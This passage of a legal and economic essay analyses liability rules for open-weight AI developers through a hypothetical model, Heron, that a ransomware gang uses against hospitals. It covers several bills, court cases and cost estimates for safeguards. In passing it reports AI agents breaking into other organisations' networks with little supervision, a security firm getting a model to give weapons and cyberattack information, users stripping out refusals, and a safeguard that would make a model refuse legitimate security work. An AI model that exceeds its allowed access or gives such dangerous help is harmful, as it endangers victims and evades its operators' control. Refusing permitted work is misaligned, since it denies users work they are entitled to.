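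The bill required developers to be able to stop a covered model's training and shut down the copies they controlled, but not other people's copies. Larkfield would have needed a way to turn off Heron on its own servers, but not on the gang's computers.

A more recent House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, may be less carefully drafted on this point. According to an article shared by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their most advanced models. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day. Open-weight developers could not comply if that duty covered downloaded copies.

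### The open-source objections and the veto

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that SB 1047 would punish original developers for what other people did with their models. She also feared that a "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on open models, since those models might disappear. The limit on the shutdown duty largely addresses that concern.

Her other objection is stronger. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained, though it did not make developers guarantee that nobody would misuse their models. If a model can help people make biological weapons and every safeguard is easy to remove, reasonable care may mean not publishing the weights. The bill's supporters could accept that result for a model that dangerous, but open-source developers worried that officials would reach the same conclusion about models whose dangers were much less certain.

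Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, thought legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the general technology alone. This works for a company that builds a medical app on Heron, because regulators can inspect the app, but it works less well for Carl's gang, whose members already break the law and will ignore any rule about applications. In that case, the original developer may be the only law-abiding business that could have reduced the danger.

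Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill. Supporters pointed out that its thresholds exempted nearly all open-source developers, including the hobbyists and university laboratories that critics often mentioned. Wiener added that developers could already be liable under tort law if they carelessly caused harm. On that view, the duty of care seems less radical, and the bill's main additions were compulsory testing, written protocols and a public enforcer.

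Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom was right about the gap, since the bill would not have covered a $5 million model trained to attack hospitals. That gap justified adding a rule for such models, but it did not justify leaving the largest ones without a duty of care.

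### What SB 53 requires instead

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so openly released models are not exempt.

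SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it adopts none of the three liability tests. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the disclosure rules or fails to follow its own framework. If Larkfield is large enough and its framework promised a hosted trial, it broke the law by skipping the trial. Without such a promise, it probably did not violate SB 53, even though the attacks were just as damaging.

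The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits Carl's gang poorly. It includes expert-level help to people making weapons of mass destruction but covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and Carl directed the attacks himself. SB 1047 would have covered him because it included cases where a model gives precise instructions to a human attacker.

SB 53 may still be of some use to the hospitals in a negligence case. If Larkfield wrote in its framework that a hosted trial was an important precaution, it would have trouble arguing to a jury that nobody thought one was necessary.

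### Texas and intentional encouragement

Texas's HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, has no minimum size or cost. It applies to AI systems that developers sell or give away in the state, so it covers Heron, which is free. Its main provision on crime forbids developing or deploying a system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

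This is close to the inducement test in *Grokster*. Larkfield foresaw that criminals would use Heron and rejected a precaution, but it did not want them to attack anybody, so it would not be liable for the attacks on the hospitals.

HB 149 differs from *Grokster* in two ways. Liability is direct, so the attorney general does not have to prove that any user committed a crime. The law may also be narrower, because encouraging someone to commit a crime is not quite the same as helping someone who has already decided to. StreamCast was liable partly because it had advertised to Napster users who were already infringing. If Larkfield advertised Heron to ransomware gangs, it could argue that they needed no encouragement. The attorney general could reasonably reply that a better tool can encourage a criminal to attack again.

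For sexual images, the law uses the other reading of the design test, under which liability depends on whether the developer made the product for a wrongful purpose. It bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. This standard is even more lenient than section 1201, which covers tools "primarily" designed to break digital locks. Ben could say that his adapter was also for drawing his former classmate in ordinary clothes. A court might not believe him, but a genuine second purpose would defeat the claim under this provision.

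HB 149 also says that a defendant is not liable if another person uses its system in a way the law prohibits. Read literally, this would protect a developer that deliberately encouraged crimes, as long as someone else committed them. A court would probably avoid this strange result by reading the rule to mean that a user's act does not by itself make the developer liable. On that reading, the rule adds little to the intent requirement, but it makes clear that the legislature chose to require intent.

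Another defence protects some developers that discover their own violations through testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave, so they have one less reason to avoid looking for problems.

Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149, and a developer gets 60 days to fix a violation before a suit begins. Larkfield could take down an advertisement in that time, but it could not recall copies that people had downloaded because of it. The hospitals would have to sue under ordinary Texas negligence law, where neither the intent requirement nor the rule on misuse by others applies.

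### The Senate plan to change the hacking law

Hawley and Murphy's plan followed several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers. Hawley led a Senate subcommittee hearing about the incidents on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argued that if a recklessly made product crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

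The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a poor fit for hacks by AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, disagreed because he thought that after several incidents a company could no longer say it did not know what its agents might do.

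Kajunju's argument has some force against a company that keeps running an agent after the agent has broken into someone's network. Like the gun makers in Mexico's lawsuit, Larkfield knows only that someone may misuse its product, so the argument is much weaker against it.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US Senate bill, would change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in two ways, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage through hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do.

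The rule for developers is again the second reading of the design test, with an added knowledge requirement. That requirement would protect few developers, because testing a model shows its developer what it can do, and a developer that skips the tests may still have reason to know. But how much fault the bill requires is somewhat unclear. Before the announcement, Roll Call reported that Hawley wanted to make companies liable for "reckless design". Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, while a developer can fail to use reasonable safeguards through ordinary carelessness. If Larkfield rejected the hosted trial without thinking about hospitals, for example, it may have been careless but not reckless. The difference is especially important because executives could go to prison.

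According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), federal and state attorneys general could enforce the new rules. The bill would also create civil liability, but the present act, which already lets some victims of hacking sue, excludes claims for "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Unless the senators remove or override that limit, Larkfield would rely on it if victims sued.

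Larkfield might also avoid liability because Heron did not act as an agent. If Carl asked Heron for a program and ran it himself, the present act already covers him as an ordinary hacker. If he built an agent on Heron and let it choose its targets, he would be the operator. A court would then have to decide whether the developer was Carl, who built the agent, or Larkfield, which trained the model inside it.

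The terms that Mills and 葉 describe do not mention open weights. A court would therefore have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if anyone who downloads the model can remove it. In the wider debate, according to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defences and transparency. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubted this. The security firm Mindgard had also got Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

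Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, would go further than the senators. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers under the hacking law. He also proposed strict liability for serious physical injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident. A patient hurt because an emergency ward closed would then not have to prove that Larkfield was careless, but she would still need to show that the incident counted as AI-related and that Larkfield was among the developers covered.

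In the autumn, it was unclear whether the bill had been introduced. On 1 October, Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to introduce it. Either way, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

The table applies each measure to the attacks on the 40 hospitals, assuming that Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to apply. In the last column, Larkfield has also advertised Heron to ransomware gangs.

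| Measure | Nearest test | Larkfield skipped the trial | Larkfield also advertised to gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Design test, asking whether a safer design was feasible | Probably liable | Almost certainly liable |
| SB 53 | None | Liable only if its framework promised a trial | No difference, unless it also broke a disclosure rule |
| HB 149 | Mainly the inducement test | Not liable | Probably liable |
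| Hawley–Murphy plan | Design test, asking whether a safer design was feasible | Liable only if Heron counts as an agent and the trial as a reasonable safeguard | The same, but its knowledge is easier to prove |

None of the four uses a usage-mix test.

### Federal override of state law

Congress could make the differences between California and Texas irrelevant by overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a federal duty of care for AI developers. Their draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

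Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would be another version of the second reading of the design test, but an official could apply it before anyone was hurt. For example, while there was still time to hold the trial, the secretary could ask Larkfield why it had rejected it.

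The effect on the hospitals would depend on what "override" covered. If Congress displaced only laws written for AI, SB 53 and HB 149 might no longer apply, but the hospitals could still sue for negligence. If it displaced all state claims about the safety of AI models, they could lose the negligence claim too. They would then need a right to sue under the federal law, since a penalty paid to the government would not replace their $500 million.

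The White House's framework is hard to place on this scale because it bans penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, and damages may not count as a penalty. A fine clearly does, but damages compensate a victim, so the hospitals could argue that the ban doesn't cover their suit. Larkfield would answer that a $500 million judgment punishes it as much as any fine.

A federal law can also defeat a state claim without mentioning it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her car should have had an airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection, and the Supreme Court held that her claim conflicted with that policy. If the commerce secretary accepted Larkfield's precautions as one of several reasonable options, Larkfield could make a similar argument against the hospitals. Congress could weaken that argument by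 stating that federal approval is only a minimum.

Other proposals would leave more room for the states. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson note. A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders in a letter on 16 September for strong federal standards that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). Senators Murphy and Brian Schatz have their own bill to protect state AI laws. Schatz argued in a statement from Murphy's office that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest" while Congress works out its own rules.

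A federal minimum would help the hospitals most in a state where negligence law is weak. It would not give Larkfield a single national rule, because a state could still impose a stricter duty of care. A company that hosts a model can add a safeguard for customers in one state, but Larkfield publishes one set of weights for everybody, so it would have to meet the strictest rule that applied to the release.

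## How the tests change developers' incentives and deter misuse

A developer that publishes one set of weights for everyone must choose its safeguards before release. Its spending on them will depend partly on what its lawyers think courts will hold against it. The table lists the main cases those lawyers would study.

| Case | What the result turned on | What the supplier knew | What it still controlled | Outcome |
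|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax (1984) | Whether the recorder was capable of substantial lawful use | Some buyers would copy unlawfully | Nothing after the sale | Sony won |
| *Napster* (2001) | Failure to block known infringing files | Specific infringing files | Its index and users' accounts | Napster lost |
| *Aimster* (2003) | No evidence of lawful use, or that prevention would cost too much | Little, because it chose not to look | The server that matched requests to files | Aimster lost |
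| *Grokster* (2005) | Encouragement of infringement | Most downloads infringed | Very little | The suppliers lost |
| *Taamneh* (2023) | Whether the companies consciously took part in an attack | ISIS used their platforms | Accounts and recommendations | The companies won |
| *Van Loon* (2024) | Whether Tornado Cash's pools are property | Not relevant | Nothing in the pools | The Treasury lost |
| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | Whether the gun makers took part in illegal sales | Some dealers sold illegally | Their own sales to distributors | The makers won |
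| *Storm* (2025) | Knowingly moving criminal money | Named hackers were using the mixer | The website, but not the pools | One conviction, two charges unresolved |
| *Cox* (2026) | Encouragement, or a service tailored to infringement | Which connections people used to infringe | Subscribers' internet access | Cox won |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024 ruling) | Whether the weights contain the artists' work, and whether Stability encouraged copying | Disputed | Nothing in downloaded copies | Undecided |
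| *Getty v. Stability AI* (2025) | Whether the weights had ever contained the photographs | Not decisive | Nothing in downloaded copies | Stability won on this point, and Getty appealed |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025) | Whether the models had memorised the lyrics | Not decisive | The models and every request | OpenAI lost |

No court in the table held a supplier responsible for its customers' wrongs merely because it had released something useful and lost control of it. Napster and Aimster ran servers that connected infringers, Grokster and StreamCast tried to attract Napster's users, and Storm and his partners kept a website running after stolen money had reached the pools. OpenAI lost in Munich because of what its own models contained. The share of lawful use did not decide any of the cases by itself.

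The cases differ most over knowledge and control. Napster and Cox both knew of specific infringements and could have closed the accounts involved, but only Napster lost. Knowledge still counted against Storm because Congress had made it part of the offence. The judges in the Getty and Munich cases looked at what the models contained, so neither knowledge nor control decided the result.

A cautious lawyer who read these cases would advise Larkfield to publish Heron, advertise it in neutral terms and run no services for it afterwards. That would reduce Larkfield's legal risk without making Heron any safer.

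### A $5 million safeguard

In economic terms, a precaution is worth taking if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost and anything that lawful users lose. Judge Learned Hand used much the same rule in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge had been careless.

Suppose that before Heron's release there is an 8% chance that criminals will use it to do $500 million of damage to hospitals. A $5 million safeguard would reduce the chance to 2% without affecting lawful users.

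Expected harm without the safeguard = 8% × $500 million = $40 million

Expected harm with it = 2% × $500 million = $10 million

The safeguard would cost $5 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm, so Larkfield should add it. But Larkfield's own costs depend on the liability rule. The next table is based on four assumptions: a legislature has applied each test to every kind of harm, victims always sue, Larkfield can pay any judgment, and Larkfield cares only about money.

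| Test | Larkfield's cost without the safeguard | Its cost with the safeguard | Its cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax rule | $0 | $5 million | Skip it |
| Usage-mix test, if Heron is within the limit | $0 | $5 million | Skip it |
| Usage-mix test, if Heron is over the limit | $40 million | $15 million | Add it |
| Inducement test, if Larkfield encouraged nobody | $0 | $5 million | Skip it |
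| Design test, asking whether a safer design was feasible | $30 million | $5 million | Add it |

Heron passes the Betamax rule because of its lawful uses, with or without the safeguard. It would almost certainly pass a usage-mix test too, since a model can do enormous damage while 99.99% of its uses are lawful. If Heron failed that test, Larkfield would pay for all the harm that users did, so it would gain from reducing that harm. Under the inducement test, a missing safeguard alone is not enough for liability.

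Under the safer-design test, Larkfield would pay for the $30 million of expected harm that it could reasonably have prevented, but not for the $10 million that would have remained even with the safeguard.

Ten economists and legal scholars, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Gary Becker, raised this problem when they supported the studios in *Grokster*. Arrow, Ayres and colleagues argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae* that immunity for any product with enough lawful use "completely destroys any incentive for the firm to do better". They took no position on whether the file-sharing companies could have changed their software, but they objected that the lower courts had treated the question as irrelevant.

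They also gave a reason for liability that applies even when no precaution is available. If a shop has to pay for accidents involving its delivery vans, it will charge more for deliveries and make fewer of them, so there will be fewer accidents. Under the safer-design test, the remaining $10 million of harm falls on the hospitals, and Larkfield has no reason to count it when deciding whether to release Heron. Strict liability would make Larkfield count that harm and give the company a reason to look for a better safeguard.

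But the comparison with delivery vans doesn't fit a free model well, because there is no price to raise. If Heron's lawful users gain $100 million and Larkfield earns only $3 million from the publicity, strict liability for $10 million could end a release that does far more good than harm.

### When the safeguard hurts lawful users

If the only available safeguard had the same price and the same effect on attacks, but also made Heron refuse much legitimate security work, lawful users would lose $60 million.

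Total cost = $5 million + $60 million = $65 million

The benefit is still $30 million, so Larkfield should leave this safeguard out. It would do so under both the Betamax rule and the inducement test, but only because neither gives it a legal reason to pay for any safeguard. For the same reason, it would wrongly leave out the safeguard in the first example.

A court applying the safer-design test would reach the right result in both examples if it had good figures. It would find the second safeguard unreasonable, so Larkfield would owe nothing for leaving it out. The court's estimate of the users' loss would not need to be very precise, since any figure above $25 million would lead to the same decision.

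A usage-mix test would produce the worst result here if Heron were over the limit. Larkfield would pay $15 million with the safeguard and $40 million without it, so it would add the safeguard, and its users would bear the $60 million loss.

Large damages can also distort the safer-design test. Suppose a court has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly deciding that Larkfield should have added the second safeguard. The expected judgment is $3 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. If the law tripled damages, the expected judgment would be $9 million, and Larkfield would save money by adding the safeguard even though it does more harm than good.

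The court must also consider what both lawful users and criminals would do instead, because counting only one group's switching would give a misleading answer. Arrow and colleagues give the example of sharing the Bible through file-sharing software, which is lawful but adds little because people can easily get a free copy elsewhere. If most security researchers could switch to another model, their loss might be $15 million instead of $60 million, and the safeguard would be worth adding. But if half of the prevented attacks would happen anyway with another model, the benefit falls to $15 million, less than the $20 million total cost.

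### The penalty for keeping control

A developer that hosts its model can do much more about misuse than one that publishes the weights, but it can also face more liability under copyright law. Anderson warns that the law may therefore "reward a lack of oversight".

The problem comes mainly from vicarious liability, which depends on control and profit. Anderson points out that OpenAI reserves a broad right to suspend users. Under the reasoning in *Napster*, a company with that right must use it as fully as its system allows. Free accounts may not help, because a court could treat them as advertising for paid ones. A research laboratory that publishes weights and charges nothing has neither control over users nor income from them.

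Suppose that hosting Heron instead of publishing its weights would prevent $30 million of expected harm to hospitals but expose Larkfield to $8 million in vicarious copyright claims. If Larkfield owes the hospitals nothing either way, publishing the weights saves it $8 million and raises the hospitals' expected losses by $30 million.

*Cox* reduced this problem by extending the Betamax rule's protection to companies that keep dealing with their customers, as Lyons's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* (2026) notes. But vicarious liability still gives developers a reason to end their involvement. Similar problems exist outside copyright. Storm and his partners kept running parts of Tornado Cash, which helped prosecutors, and under the EU product liability directive a manufacturer that can supply updates stays responsible for longer.

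The tests probably affect developers' choices less than the legal analysis suggests. Hosting brings in revenue, and the leading American companies keep their best models closed despite the extra liability risk. Liability is more likely to determine the choice of a developer that would earn little from hosting.

A safer-design test could remove much of the advantage of walking away from a model after release if courts treated the form of release as part of the design. Larkfield would then have to explain why it published Heron without first hosting it for two weeks. But courts would go too far if they treated permanent hosting as the reasonable alternative to every open release. Nobody could then publish weights without risking liability, and hospitals that need to keep records on their own computers would lose the model.

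### Diluted shares, silence and legal costs

A developer can pass a usage-mix test by adding lawful uses instead of preventing unlawful ones. Take the rival model Wren, half of whose one million uses unlawfully copy song lyrics, and suppose the limit is 10%. Its developer could bundle Wren with a free spelling checker and count each check as a use. Four million checks would be enough:

500,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 10%

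The songwriters would lose as much as before. The test would also favour general chatbots over specialised tools. A small firm's model for security researchers might fail because a few criminals use it, while a chatbot with the same hacking ability passes because millions of people use it for everyday tasks such as finding recipes.

The inducement test gives developers a reason to be careful about what they say. That can do some good, since StreamCast's advertisements to Napster's users probably attracted people who wanted to infringe. But a developer can comply by writing less down. If Larkfield's engineers discuss misuse only by phone, the studio will find no damaging emails, and the engineers who build Heron 2 won't have a record of what went wrong. A company whose lawyers review every announcement will also do better under the test than a hobbyist who jokes about piracy on a forum, even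 if their models are equally harmful.

Design rules are hardest on small developers because many of the costs don't shrink with the size of the business. A $5 million safeguard would add 10% to the cost of a model that took $50 million to train, but a university laboratory with a $2 million budget could not afford it. A court could allow for this by expecting less of a laboratory whose model can do less damage, but the laboratory would still have to pay to defend itself. Lemley and Reese (2004) cite a survey of intellectual property lawyers that put the median cost of a high-stakes copyright case at $950,000 per side, including trial and appeal.

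The law professor Michael Carrier thinks a vague standard would make this worse. In *Copyright and Innovation*, he predicts that record companies would use any requirement of "reasonable" conduct to prolong lawsuits. One record company official told him that unclear law favours copyright owners because they have more money.

Anderson argues nearly the opposite, that the present rule favours developers with a lot of capital. Both arguments can be right, because a vague rule helps whoever can afford to litigate longest. A record company can outspend a start-up it sues, and a well-funded developer can outspend a patient who sues after being injured when a hospital closed its emergency ward.

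### Evidence on investment and deterrence

The main economic argument for suing suppliers is theoretical. William Landes and Douglas Lichtman, who also signed the *Grokster* brief, argued in 2003 that one suit against a supplier is much cheaper than thousands against users. They accepted that suits against suppliers could interfere too much with lawful products. Copyright Evidence's *Landes and Lichtman (2003)* notes that they were developing an economic model. A court can use such a model to identify what to weigh, but not to determine how often suppliers respond to liability by adding safeguards and how often they give up.

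Lemley and Reese put more weight on the harm to lawful users. In a suit against an infringer, a court can decide whether that person broke the law, but in a suit against a supplier, it often has to choose between stopping everyone and stopping nobody. They thought this problem mattered less for Napster, which people used mainly to copy music, than for later networks that carried every kind of file. By that reasoning, it matters even more for a general-purpose model. But they object mainly to shutting a product down, and a duty to add a cheap safeguard before release would leave Heron available.

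The best statistical study, Lerner and Rafert's *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), examined whether a 2008 copyright ruling led venture capitalists to put more money into cloud computing. A federal appeals court had held that the cable company Cablevision did not infringe copyright by offering a video recorder that stored customers' recordings on the company's own computers. Cloud computing also involves storing customers' files. The study compared the change in investment in the United States with the change in the European Union, where the ruling had no force.

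Average quarterly investment in the American cloud companies that Lerner and Rafert identified rose from $131.0 million to $184.7 million, or 41%. In the EU it rose from $7.0 million to $8.9 million, or 27%. They estimated that the Cablevision ruling, along with French and German rulings against similar services, led to between $728 million and about $1.3 billion in extra American investment over two and a half years. They found no such increase for internet companies in general. The effect was clear for companies that store customers' files and statistically insignificant for those that mostly sell ready-made software, which is what one would expect if the ruling caused the increase.

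These results are good evidence that investors pay attention to copyright rulings, but the dollar figures are less certain. American cloud investment rose by only about $540 million over the ten quarters, so even the lowest estimate is right only if investment would otherwise have fallen. The financial crisis began at almost the same time as the ruling and may have affected American and European investors differently. The European results are weaker still. Lerner and Rafert report that French and German investment declined relative to the rest of the EU, but they had recorded no investment in either country's cloud companies just before the rulings. A technology trade association also helped fund the study.

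Lerner and Rafert's findings have two other limits when applied to Larkfield. The Cablevision case was about direct infringement, so the findings show how investors respond to copyright risk in general, not to a particular test for secondary liability. More investment is also not always better for society, and Lerner and Rafert say their analysis "does not allow us to assess social welfare" because they did not measure effects such as those on new creative work.

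Carrier studied the same issue by interviewing 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents who had worked in digital music during and after Napster, according to Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)*. In his account, the fear of lawsuits discouraged start-ups, including some whose founders had tried hard to comply with the *Napster* ruling. One said his service could block close to 100% of the files the record companies identified, but they still demanded that it remove all their music. Others described threats to sue them personally. Investors had reason to worry too, since record companies sued Napster's backers, who settled for an estimated nine-figure sum, according to Lerner and Rafert.

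Marks, the chief lawyer of the American record companies' trade association, disputed these findings in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*. He objected that Carrier's evidence was anonymous and speculative. He also pointed out that the media and entertainment sector's share of venture capital had grown from 4.6% before *Grokster* to 7.1% afterwards, although venture capitalists had warned that a ruling against Grokster would be devastating.

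Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Founders whose companies failed have a reason to blame the record companies, and Carrier had no comparison group. Marks's figures cover far more than music, and investment might have grown faster without *Grokster*. But Carrier's interviews help explain how liability can discourage a business that might win in court. The people he interviewed feared personal liability and statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. He suggests limiting both, which Congress could do without changing the test for liability.

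There is much less evidence on whether suing suppliers reduces misuse. Napster stopped its file-sharing service, settled for about $26 million and went bankrupt, according to *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*. But Lemley and Reese report that people had downloaded the rival Kazaa software 159 million times by late 2002. That count includes repeat downloads by the same people, but the Napster ruling plainly did not end file-sharing. American revenue from digital music services later grew from less than $200 million to more than $4 billion in nine years, by Marks's figures, but it is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuits from the appeal of better services.

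A judgment against an open-weight developer would probably do even less to stop existing misuse than the one against Napster, which could at least turn off its index. It would mainly affect the developer's next release and other developers, so the court's reasons would matter more than the sum it awarded. If Larkfield lost because it had skipped a particular test, other developers could run that test, but if it lost merely because somebody had misused Heron, they would learn only that publishing weights is legally risky.

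### Developers who cannot pay or are out of reach

A developer cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose Larkfield is worth $50 million and the first safeguard, which doesn't affect lawful users, would reduce the chance of a disastrous judgment by six percentage points.

Larkfield's saving = 6% × $50 million = $3 million

That is less than the $5 million cost, so even under a safer-design test Larkfield would save money by skipping a safeguard that prevents $30 million of expected harm. The safeguard would pay for itself only if Larkfield were worth more than about $83 million. Civil liability is therefore a weak deterrent against rare disasters, where the damage is far greater than the developer's assets. It is weaker still against a hobbyist who strips out Heron's refusals and has few assets to lose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that liability gives commercial developers a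 reason to take care but does not address non-commercial misuse.

Foreign developers create a similar problem. An American court can order a company in Hangzhou to pay damages, but the plaintiff may be unable to collect unless the company has assets or partners in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent and would make some deployers pay in the developers' place. Neither measure would have much effect on criminals who download Chinese weights.

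Strict rules for American developers may therefore move some misuse to foreign models instead of preventing it. In the first example, the safeguard is still worth its cost unless more than $25 million of the $30 million in harm it would have prevented happens anyway with other models. That seems quite possible if a foreign model is as good at hacking as Heron and as easy to get, but less likely if Heron is clearly better. The argument about misuse moving elsewhere is also weaker for safeguards that protect Heron's own users from mistakes, because those users are not looking for a more dangerous model.

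### Suing users, insurance and safe harbours

If victims could easily find and sue the people who harmed them, there would be less need to hold suppliers liable. The studio can find and sue Anna, who sells her T-shirts openly, but this would be much harder if millions of people were making pictures for themselves. Lemley and Reese calculated that suing a tenth of Napster's 70 million users would cost about $1.7 trillion if every case went to trial, or about $170 billion if the average case cost a tenth as much.

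A copyright owner would not have to sue that many people to discourage the rest. Arrow and colleagues note that a higher penalty can make up for a low chance of getting caught. But if Carl has a 1% chance of getting caught for an attack that costs a hospital $12.5 million, the fine would have to be $1.25 billion to match the harm on average. He could not pay that, so the state has to rely on prison, which does little to deter people in countries that will not extradite them.

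Mandatory insurance could help with developers that cannot pay large judgments. If the law required Larkfield to insure itself against the full $500 million, a well-informed insurer would charge more for Heron without the safeguard than with it. The difference could be far more than $5 million, so Larkfield would have a reason to add the safeguard even though it could never pay the judgment itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, meaning that the developer would pay without proof of fault, but only up to a cap, and victims could not sue anyone else. This rule could help the hospitals only if a criminal's attack counted as an accident.

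Insurers would struggle to set a fair price, because they have little experience of disasters caused by open-weight models and cannot see how people use them. If the premium did not depend on the safeguard, insurance would remove whatever incentive Larkfield had to add it. Compulsory insurance would also end many free releases, since a fair premium would be at least $10 million even with the safeguard. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by requiring insurance only for the most dangerous models.

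The hospitals can also buy insurance, and their insurers may insist that they fix known flaws. Arrow and colleagues argue that if an airport had to pay for all the harm its noise caused, people might build houses nearby with thin windows. Likewise, a hospital that expected Larkfield to pay for every attack would have less reason to update its software.

A safe harbour protects suppliers from liability if they take certain precautions. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts users' files can avoid damages if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing infringing material after learning of it. Arrow and colleagues approve of pairing immunity with duties in this way. They also suggest that an innocently involved supplier could face only an injunction, not damages.

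The 1998 act's safe harbours would give Larkfield little protection. Lemley and Reese explain that a company that only distributes file-sharing software may not count as a service provider, and the same could be true of one that only publishes weights. To qualify, providers must also remove files and cut off repeat infringers, which requires continuing control. A safe harbour for open weights would have to depend on what developers can do before release, such as testing the model, filtering its training data and giving security firms early access.

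With a definite list of precautions, small developers would know what to do and would need fewer lawyers. But a list can go out of date, and large companies may lobby for expensive requirements that their rivals cannot meet. Developers would also have no reason to do more than the list required, even if a much better safeguard appeared soon afterward.

A safe harbour also has no effect unless the supplier faces liability without it. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor warned that internet providers no longer had much reason to comply with the 1998 act. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could find out whether providers are abandoning the act's requirements, then change the incentives or make some requirements compulsory. A safe harbour for open-weight developers would have the same weakness if the Betamax rule already protected them, because Larkfield would not spend $5 million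 to qualify for protection it already had.
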